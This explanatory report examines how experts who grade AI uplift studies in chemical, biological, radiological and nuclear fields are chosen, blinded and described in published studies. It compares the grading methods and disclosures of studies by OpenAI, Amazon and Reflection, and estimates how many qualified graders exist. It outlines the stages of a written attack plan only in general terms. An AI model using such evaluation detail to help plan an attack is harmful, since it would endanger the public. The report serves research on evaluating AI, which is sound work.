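# Recruiting and Vetting Expert Graders for Studies of AI Uplift in Weapons-Relevant Fields

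## What do graders do in an uplift study, and why must they be experts?

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with an AI model and without it, or with a different model. The uplift is the gain the model gives its user. Researchers have run such studies on programmers, lawyers and students. Some also test whether a model would help someone plan a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attack. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had experience running uplift studies. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse by an attacker.

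In studies of attack planning, participants usually write a plan that nobody will carry out, and specialists called graders read and score it. The study's result is a comparison of these scores, so if the graders misjudge the plans, statistical analysis cannot correct the error.

### One plan, from participant to score

The organisers first divide the participants into groups, or arms. In the simplest design, which OpenAI used with GPT-4 in 2024, one arm has the internet and the other has the internet and a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a trial that compared two models instead. Ten participants used Beam, made by the AI developer Reflection, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model that was already openly available. Such a trial can show whether Beam adds to the existing danger, but not how much more either model helps than a search engine does.

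*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes the procedure in enough detail to follow one plan through it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A non-expert participant receives a scenario that fixes the weapon, the target, the budget and the imagined attacker's life story, and in a six-hour session writes a plan that follows a threat chain, the sequence of stages an attack would need. For the chemical and biological scenarios, the written stages ran from acquiring resources through production and weaponization to deployment and evading defences. Everyone writes in the first person and the future tense, so the plans look broadly alike.

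At the end of the session, a facilitator checks the plan and cuts any phrase that reveals its origin, such as a remark about what the model told the writer. This is part of blinding, which means hiding from graders which arm of the study a plan came from. Graders have to be blinded because participants rarely can be. A participant who talks to a model for six hours knows it, and the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried that people's expectations of AI then affect how they perform. Cutting phrases is imperfect, since a grader may still recognise a model's prose style and guess the arm.

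Two kinds of grader now read the plan. A technical grader rates the accuracy and completeness of the science and engineering at every stage, and how likely each stage is to succeed. An operational grader has a background in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or the police, and judges how well the attacker would carry out the non-scientific parts and how likely the security forces are to stop the plot. Both also estimate the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and cause mass casualties. They score the plan using a rubric, which is a written set of criteria and points.

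Graders need to use judgment even when they have a rubric. In the Amazon study, they had to score each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, even when they had just rated an earlier one close to hopeless. They also had to allow for the participants' limited time. A few bare bullet points could earn a high mark for completeness if the grader felt fairly certain that the writer could have filled in the detail, but graders had to deduct marks for a missing crucial step. Only someone who knows the work can judge whether the writer of a brief plan understands the omitted detail, or notice that a crucial step is missing. Graders also need expertise to spot errors, because a language model writes wrong steps as fluently as right ones. A lay grader who rewarded fluency would favor the arm that had the model.

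Gupta and colleagues then averaged each plan's scores across its graders and compared the arms. They added a grader when two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. They counted an increase as material only if it was statistically significant and at least one point, a tenth of the scale. They required this both for plans written from scratch and for older plans that participants revised with the model. Two graders could therefore differ by two points, twice the minimum material increase, without a further grader being added. Random disagreement like this mostly cancels out over dozens of plans, but a bias that the graders share does not if it affects one arm more than the other.

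Averaging scores is one way to deal with disagreement among graders. For the trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning used a Delphi process, in which they scored, learned how the others had judged and scored again. Meta then pooled the scores for the separate stages and found no significant uplift.

Rubrics in this field are also deliberately incomplete, because a full list of what a working plan must contain would come close to a recipe. Such a list would be an information hazard, meaning true information that could lead to harm if it spread. Nemesys Insights built a rubric of 14 indicators for Reflection's trial, and its experts left out several key indicators for this reason. A plan could therefore earn full marks and still lack something essential, and only a reader who already knew what was missing would notice.

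### Why judgement stands in for observation

Nobody can lawfully or safely carry out an attack plan, so graders' scores can't be checked against real outcomes. In a drug trial, by contrast, researchers can see whether patients recovered. Gupta and colleagues call their graders' ratings "projective" and regard this as an irreducible property of such research.

Technical and operational graders in the study both estimated how likely the model-assisted biological plans were to cause mass casualties. The technical graders' average was 2.6%, below the study's 4% threshold, while the operational graders' average was 19.6%, nearly five times the threshold. The researchers had decided to use the lower average. They also had other grounds for finding no material uplift in biology, and the overall verdict did not depend on this choice. But no observation can establish which panel was closer to the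 truth, and history provides only a rough check. The researchers derived the threshold from a database of 89 past biological plots. None had caused 100 casualties, so they had to extrapolate from four cases with ten or more.

Some researchers observe laboratory work instead. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers randomly split ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology into two groups of five. One group had the internet, and the other also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure, using harmless materials, to alter bacteria to make a precursor of insulin.

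Success in this pilot depended on physical results, not on anyone's opinion of a text. The main daily indicator was whether the bacteria had grown overnight, and at the end a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass, was used to test for the product. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished the procedure, against one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The mass spectrometer detected no product for two of those seven people, one in each group, although both had completed all three days. Someone who grades a written plan has no equivalent final test to reveal such failures.

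Five people per arm are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim one. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the totals in both arms. The pilot is more useful for its description of good outcome measures. The researchers want outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement, so they prefer a reading of a sample's density to a note that someone had produced "a high yield".

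Observing participants in a laboratory has drawbacks. The first requirement on the Los Alamos list is safety, which rules out any material that is hazardous or could become so through a beginner's mistake. Researchers therefore observe work on a harmless stand-in, and someone with expertise must judge at the start of the study, rather than at the end, whether it resembles the dangerous task closely enough. A laboratory study also covers only part of the threat chain, since nobody can watch a participant deploy a weapon or evade the police. And it can take months to plan and run, which is too long to repeat for every new model. For these reasons, researchers still use written plans despite their weakness.

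A larger trial shows more clearly how far written and practical performance can differ. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work, with success criteria fixed in advance and assessors who did not know which participants had access to leading models. Of the participants with access, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Models of that generation were already outperforming experts on written biology tests. They seemed to help people get further through the intermediate steps, but they also frequently gave wrong specifics, and participants with the models requested the correct materials about as often as those without them. The trial suggests that a convincing description is weak evidence that a person can do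 what it describes, though it does not prove that graders overrate attack plans, because nobody graded one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

### What the scores decide

Most large developers have published safety frameworks that set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises to strengthen safeguards or delay a release. Uplift scores are part of the evidence for whether a model has reached a threshold. After its graders' scores pointed to material uplift in the radiological scenarios, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters and tested again before wider release. Developers report their tests of a model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude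 Sonnet 4 (2025) includes uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, and released it under stricter safeguards. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also lists two biology uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and that New York and California require developers to report theirs publicly.

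A uniformly harsh grader does limited damage to a comparison between arms, because the harshness lowers both arms' scores. But the same harshness can make a dangerous model look safe when its scores are compared with a fixed threshold, and it can hide a difference between arms if it pushes most plans down to zero. In Reflection's trial, a single expert applied the rubric to all 20 plans and gave 17 of them zero, so the trial's conclusion depends on whether those zeros were right. The Kimi K3 arm averaged 6.6 points and the Beam arm 0.4, but one plan with 56 points supplied about 85% of the Kimi total. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, concluded that neither model gives novices material help, and used the trial as one input to its rating of Beam's biological risk as "Limited".

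The question graders must answer is also getting harder. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological findings for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats several of its models as a significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic now assesses whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

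### Four demands on a grader

A grader needs experience with the particular stage and agent in the plan. A doctorate in some other branch of biology may be of little use. The grader must also know enough to find the flaw in even the best plan, which a weaker grader would miss. Because graders read many plans for mass harm and know how to correct them, organisers must be able to trust them with the material. Graders should also be independent, with no financial, professional or intellectual stake in whether the model passes.

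It is hard to find all this in one person. The most direct conflict is between knowledge and trust, since the specialist best able to spot the error in a plan is also best able to fix it. People who learned about weapons in government service have usually passed background checks, but their secrecy obligations may prevent them from explaining a score to a private company, or from taking the work at all. A university scientist is freer to speak and may have no tie to any developer, but may also lack a security clearance, which is the government's formal permission to see classified information, and experience with the later stages of the threat chain.

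The small size of the field makes it harder to find independent graders. Someone with the right specialty, a clean background check and grading experience may well have gained that experience in a developer's earlier studies. Even the Los Alamos researchers, who work at a national laboratory, relied on OpenAI for access to the model and thanked two of its staff for technical help. A panel can spread the requirements over several people, as the division into technical and operational graders already does. But the specialist still needs clearance, because otherwise the organisers may be unable to show them the plan, and a cleared generalist would have to grade it alone.

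## Who graded the published studies, and what do the reports disclose?

The published studies used anywhere from one unnamed specialist to a panel of 67 people to score answers, and the reports differ almost as much in what they disclose about these graders. This section compares three studies: OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights that covered all four CBRN fields, and Reflection's trial of its Beam model. OpenAI's study is the oldest and tested GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Its grading is still worth studying because OpenAI described its main scorer more precisely than some developers do today. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and fifty students each received five written tasks, one for each stage of the threat chain. Half of each group had GPT-4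 as well as the internet.

| Study | Graders | Credentials | Who recruited them | Who wrote the rubric | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Two people, with a model as a third check | Main scorer: doctorate in virology and over ten years in dual-use threat assessment | Main scorer came from Gryphon Scientific | Gryphon Scientific | The second expert's field, employer and recruitment; how often the checks changed a score |
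| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 67 people, filling 46 technical and 32 operational places | A doctorate, finished or well advanced, or specialist experience | The study team, through academic contacts, mailing lists and social media | The study's authors, from Amazon and Nemesys | Graders' employers; how many were still students; how often they agreed |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | One person | "Subject-matter expert" | Not stated | Nemesys, with two outside influenza specialists | The scorer's field and employer; whether the scorer knew which model each participant had used |

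### Who counts as an expert

OpenAI's main scorer worked for Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that also wrote the tasks. The scorer had a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience assessing dual-use threats, the dangers of science that can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. This background was very well suited to the job, since the scorer had spent a career on much the same question as the study. But each of the five tasks concerned a different biological agent and process, so that no participant could combine the answers into a complete route to a weapon. As a result, one virologist had to judge a wider range of problems than most careers cover.

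Gupta and colleagues needed far more graders and set lower requirements. Technical graders needed either expertise in CBRN weapons themselves or a doctorate in the relevant field, finished or at an advanced stage and preferably in a branch close to the weapon in the scenario. For the radiological and nuclear scenarios, decades of technical work in a nuclear reactor setting also qualified. For operational graders, the doctorate had to concern the tactics of terrorists, organised criminals or other violent groups. Substantial peer-reviewed work on the subject also qualified, as did long service, typically ten years or more, in military, intelligence or police roles related to terrorism or organised crime.

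An advanced doctoral student could therefore grade attack plans without having worked on weapons. Graders in the same study also rated the quality of the model's instruction on a four-level scale, and the researchers equated the second level, "Near Expert", with a doctoral student or teaching assistant. A student grader would have had to decide whether the model had reached a level above the student's own, as the study defined it. Graders awarded one of the top two levels in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry. The gap may reflect the model's abilities, but the two panels of a dozen people may also have had different ideas of what an expert sounds like.

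There are reasons to admit students as graders. Someone in the last year of a doctorate may have spent more time at the bench recently than a professor has in a decade, and the study needed at least two technical opinions on each of hundreds of plans. But Gupta and colleagues give only the minimum entry criteria, so a reader cannot tell whether the twelve biology graders were all veterans of defence laboratories or all students.

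Reflection discloses least. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* it calls its scorer a subject-matter expert and adds nothing about the subject.

### Counting the graders

Gupta and colleagues list 46 technical graders (12 chemical, 12 biological, 11 radiological and 11 nuclear) and 32 operational graders, most of whom worked across several fields. These add up to 78, but in their conclusion they give a total of 67. They do not explain the difference, though they say the radiological and nuclear experts "largely coincided". If the same 11 people filled both panels, the total would be exactly 67. This is an inference, and "largely" may mean that the overlap was incomplete. If the inference is right, 35 scientists and engineers covered the four kinds of weapon, and the figure of 46 counts 11 of them twice.

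The researchers found these graders through much the same channels as their participants. They used professors and other specialists they already knew, public mailing lists for students and faculty, and direct approaches on social media.

The reliability of a score depends more on how many people read each plan than on the size of the panel. Two technical and two operational graders scored every plan, and a third of either kind could join when a pair disagreed. Each biological plan therefore received two or three scientific opinions, even though the panel had twelve members. In OpenAI's study, one person did the first scoring of about 500 answers, rating each on three scales.

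An advantage of using one scorer is that any harshness affects both arms alike. With a pool of graders, a plan's score depends partly on who grades it, and one arm could score higher because lenient graders read more of its plans. Researchers can prevent this by giving every grader a similar mix of plans from each arm. Gupta and colleagues do not describe how they assigned plans to graders. If they did so at random, much of the difference in leniency between arms would have evened out, since each field had at least 120 participants.

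### Second opinions

Extra graders help most when they judge separately. Gupta and colleagues had their graders score each plan independently, and added another grader when estimates of likelihood differed by 30 percentage points. OpenAI reports that a second outside expert "confirmed" the first one's scores, which suggests that the second expert saw them and looked for mistakes. This catches errors, but it is weaker than grading independently because people tend to accept a score they have already seen. OpenAI does not state how many scores changed or who decided the final scores.

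A model then checked the scores a third time. OpenAI describes it only as "our model autograder", so it was presumably built on one of the company's own models. Half the answers came from people with access to GPT-4. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of this kind, cites research in which automated graders recognised text from models of their own family and scored it more highly. In OpenAI's study, such a bias would have raised the GPT-4 group's scores and overstated the danger. It probably had little effect, since two people had already settled on a score, but readers cannot check this.

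Adding more graders would not fix some errors. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant detail, and their completeness scores were higher by 0.82 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.41 among the students. The company cautioned that people who work from the internet may not write down everything they find. Even if many blinded graders had agreed on every score, the scores could still partly reflect how much participants wrote.

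The accuracy scores rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, but OpenAI says in a footnote that a difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. Slightly stricter or more generous marking could have changed a result this close to the significance threshold, so it is a pity that OpenAI did not publish how well its two experts agreed.

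Meta's Llama 3 trial took a third approach, in which experts saw how the others had judged and then scored again. A grader who had missed something could correct their score, which averaging does not allow, but a confident colleague could also sway the rest of the panel. None of the studies compared these methods on the same plans, so which works best for attack plans is an open question.

### How much the rubric left to the grader

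Scores depend more on the grader's own knowledge when the rubric is less detailed. Gryphon Scientific started from a gold-standard answer to each task and wrote detailed, point-by-point distinctions for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A participant who missed an early step earned no accuracy points for later steps in that part of the task, because in practice the failure would have ended the attempt.

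Amazon's graders followed almost the opposite rule, scoring each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. A plan with a fatal mistake near the start but sound work afterwards would score badly under Gryphon's rule and quite well under Amazon's. Comparing scores between the two studies would therefore make little sense, even if the same person had graded both.

Gupta and colleagues also left far more to their graders' judgement. The instructions asked for a best estimate on each scale and told graders that the organisers did not need to know which steps were missing or why a step was wrong. This keeps corrected attack plans, which would be a serious hazard, out of the study's files. It also means that if two graders differ by five points, an adjudicator can add a third score, but nobody can look up the reasons for the first two. The grader's credentials are then almost the only reason to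 believe the score, and Gupta and colleagues do not give them for the individuals on this panel.

For the Beam trial, Nemesys Insights tried to put more of the expertise into the rubric. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, two outside specialists who knew influenza laboratory research and the virus in the scenario worked with the firm's own experts to choose the 14 indicators, the criteria for passing each one, and the weights. The scorer marked each indicator as a pass or a fail. These marks made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% reflected how far the plan had progressed through the stages in order. Nemesys designed the weighting so that the client could adjust it to give more importance to single steps or to an unbroken sequence. Reflection does not state whether it made any changes.

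The scorer's own specialty arguably matters less under such a rubric, but the scorer still has to decide whether a beginner's vague paragraph passes. Reflection does describe the background of the people who wrote the rubric.

### Twenty plans and one scorer

The participants in the Beam trial had no STEM background, and none had studied beyond undergraduate level. Each had five hours to plan laboratory work on a single dangerous virus and could consult only the assigned model, whose identity Reflection hid behind an alias. Reflection's analysis excluded a twenty-first person, who did not finish.

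Seventeen of the twenty plans scored zero, so both groups had a median of zero. Judging by the averages in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the other three were the Kimi K3 plan with 56 points, another Kimi K3 plan with about 10, and a Beam plan with about 4. Without the 56-point plan, the Kimi mean drops to about 1.1, against 0.4 for Beam. Almost all of the difference between the models therefore comes from one person's judgment of one plan.

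The zeros are just as puzzling. If all 14 indicators counted toward the score, a plan that scored zero met none of them. Yet on a separate written test about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Several things could explain why people with five hours and such a model scored zero. They may not have known what to ask. The model may have refused to help, since Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests on another of Reflection's tests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Or the scorer may have applied the criteria more strictly than intended. A second grader could have tested this last explanation with little effort, since there were only 20 plans to read.

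Reflection acknowledges many of the trial's limits: estimates from 20 participants are uncertain, one submission can change an average substantially, nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and results for one virus may not apply to other threats. It sees only slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3.

Even so, the data are too limited to support its conclusion that neither model materially helps novices. A trial too small to detect a difference between two models is also too small to show that neither ever helps, and one Kimi user in ten did produce a plan that scored 56 points. Reflection also doesn't list among the limitations that one person gave all the scores. This matters less than it might, because Reflection had other biology tests to draw on.

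Reflection discloses much more about the automated graders it used for some of those other tests. A jury of three models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, graded free-text biology answers, and a strict majority decided whether an answer was correct. The report does not describe its human scorer in similar detail, though one sentence would have been enough.

### Trials by RAND and Anthropic

A table at the end of Gupta and colleagues' paper lists their study alongside ten others. In one of these, a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64; chance alone would often produce a difference as large). The table also includes a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts in three arms, and Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4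 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had eight to ten people per condition.

The table has columns for sample size, design and statistical method, but none for graders. Only two rows mention graders, both about Amazon's work: the 67 specialists in the new study, and three who scored 120 prompts in an earlier test of the company's Nova Premier model. Readers can therefore see how many people wrote plans in each study, but learn very little about who judged those plans.

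The omission is particularly unfortunate for Anthropic's 2025 trial because the table gives the result as a ratio, 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. This ratio divides the scores with the model by the scores without it, so it can change with a grader's severity even when the difference between the scores stays the same. Suppose the two arms average 50 and 20 points, a ratio of 2.5. A stricter grader who takes five points off every plan leaves the difference at 30 but raises the ratio to 3, which would make the model seem more dangerous on the basis of the same plans. To interpret the ratio, readers need to know who the graders were and how they used the bottom of the scale.

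McCaslin and colleagues cite this trial in a passage about privately developed tests with limited documentation. They write that such a trial can provide valuable information, but its value may be limited if outsiders cannot examine the method.

### What a report should say about its graders

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for what developers should document. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria, most of which have two levels, minimum and full credit. The criteria assess only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for an honest account of a poor test.

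The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions put directly to a model. An appendix adds preliminary advice on uplift studies, including tasks, participants, control groups and training in using AI, but nothing specific on graders. However, the requirements for benchmarks with human graders are easy to apply to uplift studies, because reading a participant's plan is much like reading a model's long answer.

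The first requirements are that a report identify the institution behind the rubric, give the rubric authors' qualifications if it is not an established public one, and explain the developer's role if the developer worked with an outside group. For full credit, the report should also describe any quality control, such as a review by independent experts.

At minimum, a report should give the graders' qualifications and institutional affiliations. Full credit also requires their number, how the organisers recruited them and, where relevant, what training they received. McCaslin and colleagues warn that too few graders make scores unreliable and that the recruitment method can bias a panel. They allow a report to leave out anything that would identify an individual. In a field this small, that exception could cover much of the information, because an employer and a specialty may be enough to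 identify someone.

A report should at least summarise the grading instructions and state whether the graders were blind to the source of each answer. For full credit, it should also give the number of independent graders per item and explain how the organisers resolved disagreements. The authors see risks in the common methods of resolving them, because a majority vote can hide legitimate dissent and a single arbiter can gain too much influence.

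The last requirement is the level of agreement. A general statement that it was high satisfies the minimum, and full credit calls for a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. This measures how much more often two graders agree than they would by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance is important when most plans fail. If a second grader had read the 20 Beam and Kimi plans and also given 17 of them zero, the two graders would be expected to match on about 75% of the plans even if they had assigned their zeros at random. If they matched on 16 of the 20, the raw agreement of 80% would sound respectable, but kappa would be only about 0.2. They would have agreed on only one plan that deserved any points, and it might not have been the plan that scored 56.

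None of the three studies in the table above meets all these requirements, and each falls short on different ones. OpenAI gives good information about its first scorer, the blinding and the origin of the rubric, and prints sample criteria, but it gives almost no information about the second expert. Gupta and colleagues do best on process. They publish excerpts from the instructions, confirm that graders did not know whether a plan's author had used the model, and state exactly when an extra grader stepped in. They also report the number of graders and how they found them, which count towards full credit, but omit affiliations, which are part of the minimum. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* meets much of the standard for describing the rubric but discloses almost nothing the standard requires about the person who applied it.

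Agreement between graders is the only item that all three reports omit. Reflection used one grader, so it had no agreement to report. Amazon's omission is harder to understand, because Gupta and colleagues had to know how often two scores differed by three or more points to apply their rule about extra graders. They did not publish that figure, though readers could have learned a great deal from it alone.

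Secrecy explains few of these gaps. An information hazard is a good reason to withhold a rubric, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which can then vouch for them in the report. But disclosing a kappa or a grader's field of study would not help an attacker. Such details would also take up little space, since the sample text in STREAM, about an imaginary panel of five microbiologists, covers recruitment, training, payment and conflicts of interest in three sentences.

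The one systematic comparison based on the standard does not cover these omissions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria they tallied, at least one report met the requirement in part or in full. No report met the other seven, even in part. Like the standard, the comparison excluded uplift trials, so it did not assess the people who graded Anthropic's.

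One of their examples shows how omitting a detail can mislead readers. OpenAI had reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that the newer model was no more capable. OpenAI had used a format with a single right answer, but when the test's designers required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement by letting both models reach its ceiling. A strict grader can also hide differences by giving models zeros, and unless the report describes the grading, readers will attribute those zeros to the models' lack of ability.

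## How many people can do this grading, and how are they recruited?

How hard it is for a developer to find graders depends on the experience they need. The largest group of candidates has a relevant degree, such as a doctorate in microbiology, chemistry or nuclear engineering. Fewer people have handled the class of agent in the plan being graded or used the technique it relies on. Probably fewer again have assessed weapons programmes, which means judging from incomplete evidence whether someone could build a weapon and use it. These groups overlap only in part. A former weapons inspector may have no experience of growing viruses, and even a virologist with thirty years in the laboratory may never have had to ask where a beginner with a small budget would fail.

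### Estimates of the pool

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) offers a rough estimate for biologists. It models how much AI might raise the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. It assumes that about 150,000 people hold doctorates in wet-lab biology, which is done at a bench with physical samples, and that about 20% of them could make a virus in a laboratory. That comes to about 30,000 people.

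Righetti's figure of 30,000 counts possible attackers rather than potential graders, so it includes anyone who could make a virus if they tried, even if they never have. A grader needs enough practice to recognise other people's mistakes. The inputs are also one researcher's round numbers. The model's total for everyone able to engineer a virus, with or without a doctorate, is 89,000, with a 90% interval of 23,000 to 405,000. The estimate also covers only viruses, whereas Amazon's biological scenario involved a bacterium.

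For the same reason, the model has no figure for chemists or nuclear engineers. Gupta and colleagues covered all four CBRN fields, but they report only how many graders they recruited, not how many qualified people they could have approached. Their technical panels were nearly equal in size, probably because the team was filling quotas, so the sizes don't show whether chemists are easier to find than nuclear engineers. The one hint of scarcity in the entry criteria is that only the radiological and nuclear panels accepted decades of reactor work in place of a doctorate or weapons expertise, but this may just reflect how people in that field learn their trade.

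People who have assessed weapons programmes are the hardest to count, because governments employ many of them and have little reason to publish headcounts. Gupta and colleagues accepted expertise in CBRN weapons as a qualification but do not say how many of their graders had it.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives some reason to doubt that bench scientists could stand in for these assessors. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 forecasters with strong records to predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet-only group and 40% of the group with language models to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters were much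 closer, at 8% and 16%, and the biosecurity experts fell in between.

Seventeen virologists are a small sample, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Predicting a group's success rate also differs from grading one plan. Still, Amazon's technical graders had to estimate how likely a beginner was to succeed at each stage, and someone who has found a procedure easy for decades may well overestimate that likelihood.

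### What recruitment figures are worth

The number of specialists other projects have recruited also gives a sense of the pool's size. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study yet of expert views on language models and bioweapons. They came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, 11 in biosecurity alone, and 8 in wet-lab biology alone.

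The institute also asked when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Like the 46 forecasters, the people who write and take such a test have relevant knowledge, and some could probably grade a plan.

Neither group's size shows how many people could do this grading, because it depends on how many people the organisers wanted, where they looked, what they offered and who had time. If five teams are enough for a human baseline, nobody has a reason to look for a sixth. The figures can overstate the pool, since forecasters don't have to read attack plans and the institute could recruit people whom a grading study would have to turn away for lack of clearance. They can also understate it, since the wet-lab biologists who took part are a tiny fraction of those who exist. The 59%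 share with both kinds of expertise may be inflated, because the participants assessed themselves and the institute searched in places where the combination is common.

The number of specialists who refused to grade would be more informative. Gupta and colleagues report that they invited over 7,000 people to write plans, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable work, but they give no such figures for their graders. It would matter a great deal whether they had to approach a hundred specialists or two thousand to fill the panels.

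Overlap between panels would help too. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for graders:

estimated pool = (size of panel 1 × size of panel 2) ÷ number of people on both

If two developers each recruited 12 biologists and six people sat on both panels, the estimated pool would be 12 × 12 ÷ 6, or 24 people. With one person on both, it would be 144. The method assumes that the developers recruited independently. If both went through the same contacts, the overlap would be larger and the pool would look smaller than it is. Developers could compare their panels confidentially through a government institute.

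### The reading load in one study

The number of graders a study needs is easier to calculate than the number available. Gupta and colleagues do not publish the grading workload, but their group sizes allow a minimum estimate. In biology, 45 participants wrote a plan without the model and later revised it with the model, producing two plans each. Another 45 worked only without the model and 49 only with it, for a total of 90 + 45 + 49 = 184 plans. With two technical ratings per plan, the 12 biologists had 368 ratings to share, or about 31 each.

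The table applies the same arithmetic to the other fields. The last column shows what would happen if every plan needed a third opinion.

| Panel | Plans | Minimum ratings | Graders | Plans per grader | With a third grader on every plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, technical | 182 | 364 | 12 | 30 | 46 |
| Biological, technical | 184 | 368 | 12 | 31 | 46 |
| Radiological and nuclear, technical | 343 | 686 | 11, if the panels were the same people | 62 | 94 |
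| Operational, all fields | 709 | 1,418 | 32 | 44 | 66 |

These are averages, and some graders may have read far more than others. The radiological and nuclear figure depends on the inference that the same 11 people filled both panels. Two separate panels would have averaged about 30 and 33 plans per person. The group sizes add up to 531 participants, four more than the total in the text, so the sums could be slightly off.

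A technical grader gave each plan three scores per stage and two overall. Participants in the biological scenario wrote up five stages, so each biologist grading their plans gave 17 scores per plan and more than 500 in total.

Gupta and colleagues do not state how long a plan took to grade or what the graders earned. If a plan took an hour, a biologist would have worked for about 31 hours and a specialist covering both radiological and nuclear plans for 62. All the ratings together would have taken over 2,800 hours.

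A dozen biologists could get through that in a week, so one study is manageable. Finding enough graders becomes harder when several developers need them at once, or when one developer has to repeat the exercise, as Amazon did after it changed its model. Four studies of this size with no shared graders would need 48 biologists, which is more than all the specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, some of whom had no wet-lab experience.

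A heavy load can also distort the scores, because a grader on their fiftieth plan may have become stricter or may just be tired. If the organisers mix the plans well, this affects all the arms about equally. But in a design like Amazon's, participants revise their plans on a second day, so graders who read plans in order of arrival would see the revised ones last. A gradual change in strictness would then look like an effect of the model.

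### How organisers find graders

A developer can hire a specialist contractor, as OpenAI did with Gryphon Scientific and as Amazon and Reflection both did with Nemesys Insights. This saves months because the firm already knows whom to ask and how to handle the material. But the firm also brings its own circle of experts and its own idea of a workable plan, so studies that use the same firm are less independent of one another than they appear from the developers' separate reports.

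Organisers can also use their own professional networks, which is how Gupta and colleagues found graders. Government laboratories are a third source. Their staff may have handled agents that few university departments keep, and many already hold a clearance. However, the laboratory must agree to lend them, and it may not want to if it has urgent work.

Most of these routes end in referrals from one specialist to another. Paskov and colleagues recruited this way for their interviews with people who had run uplift studies. They started with researchers who had published studies, asked interviewees for more names, and approached 53 people, of whom 16 took part. In later rounds, interviewees kept suggesting people already on the list, which Paskov and colleagues took as a sign that they had nearly exhausted the population they could reach. One interviewee described the AI uplift world as "still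 kind of small."

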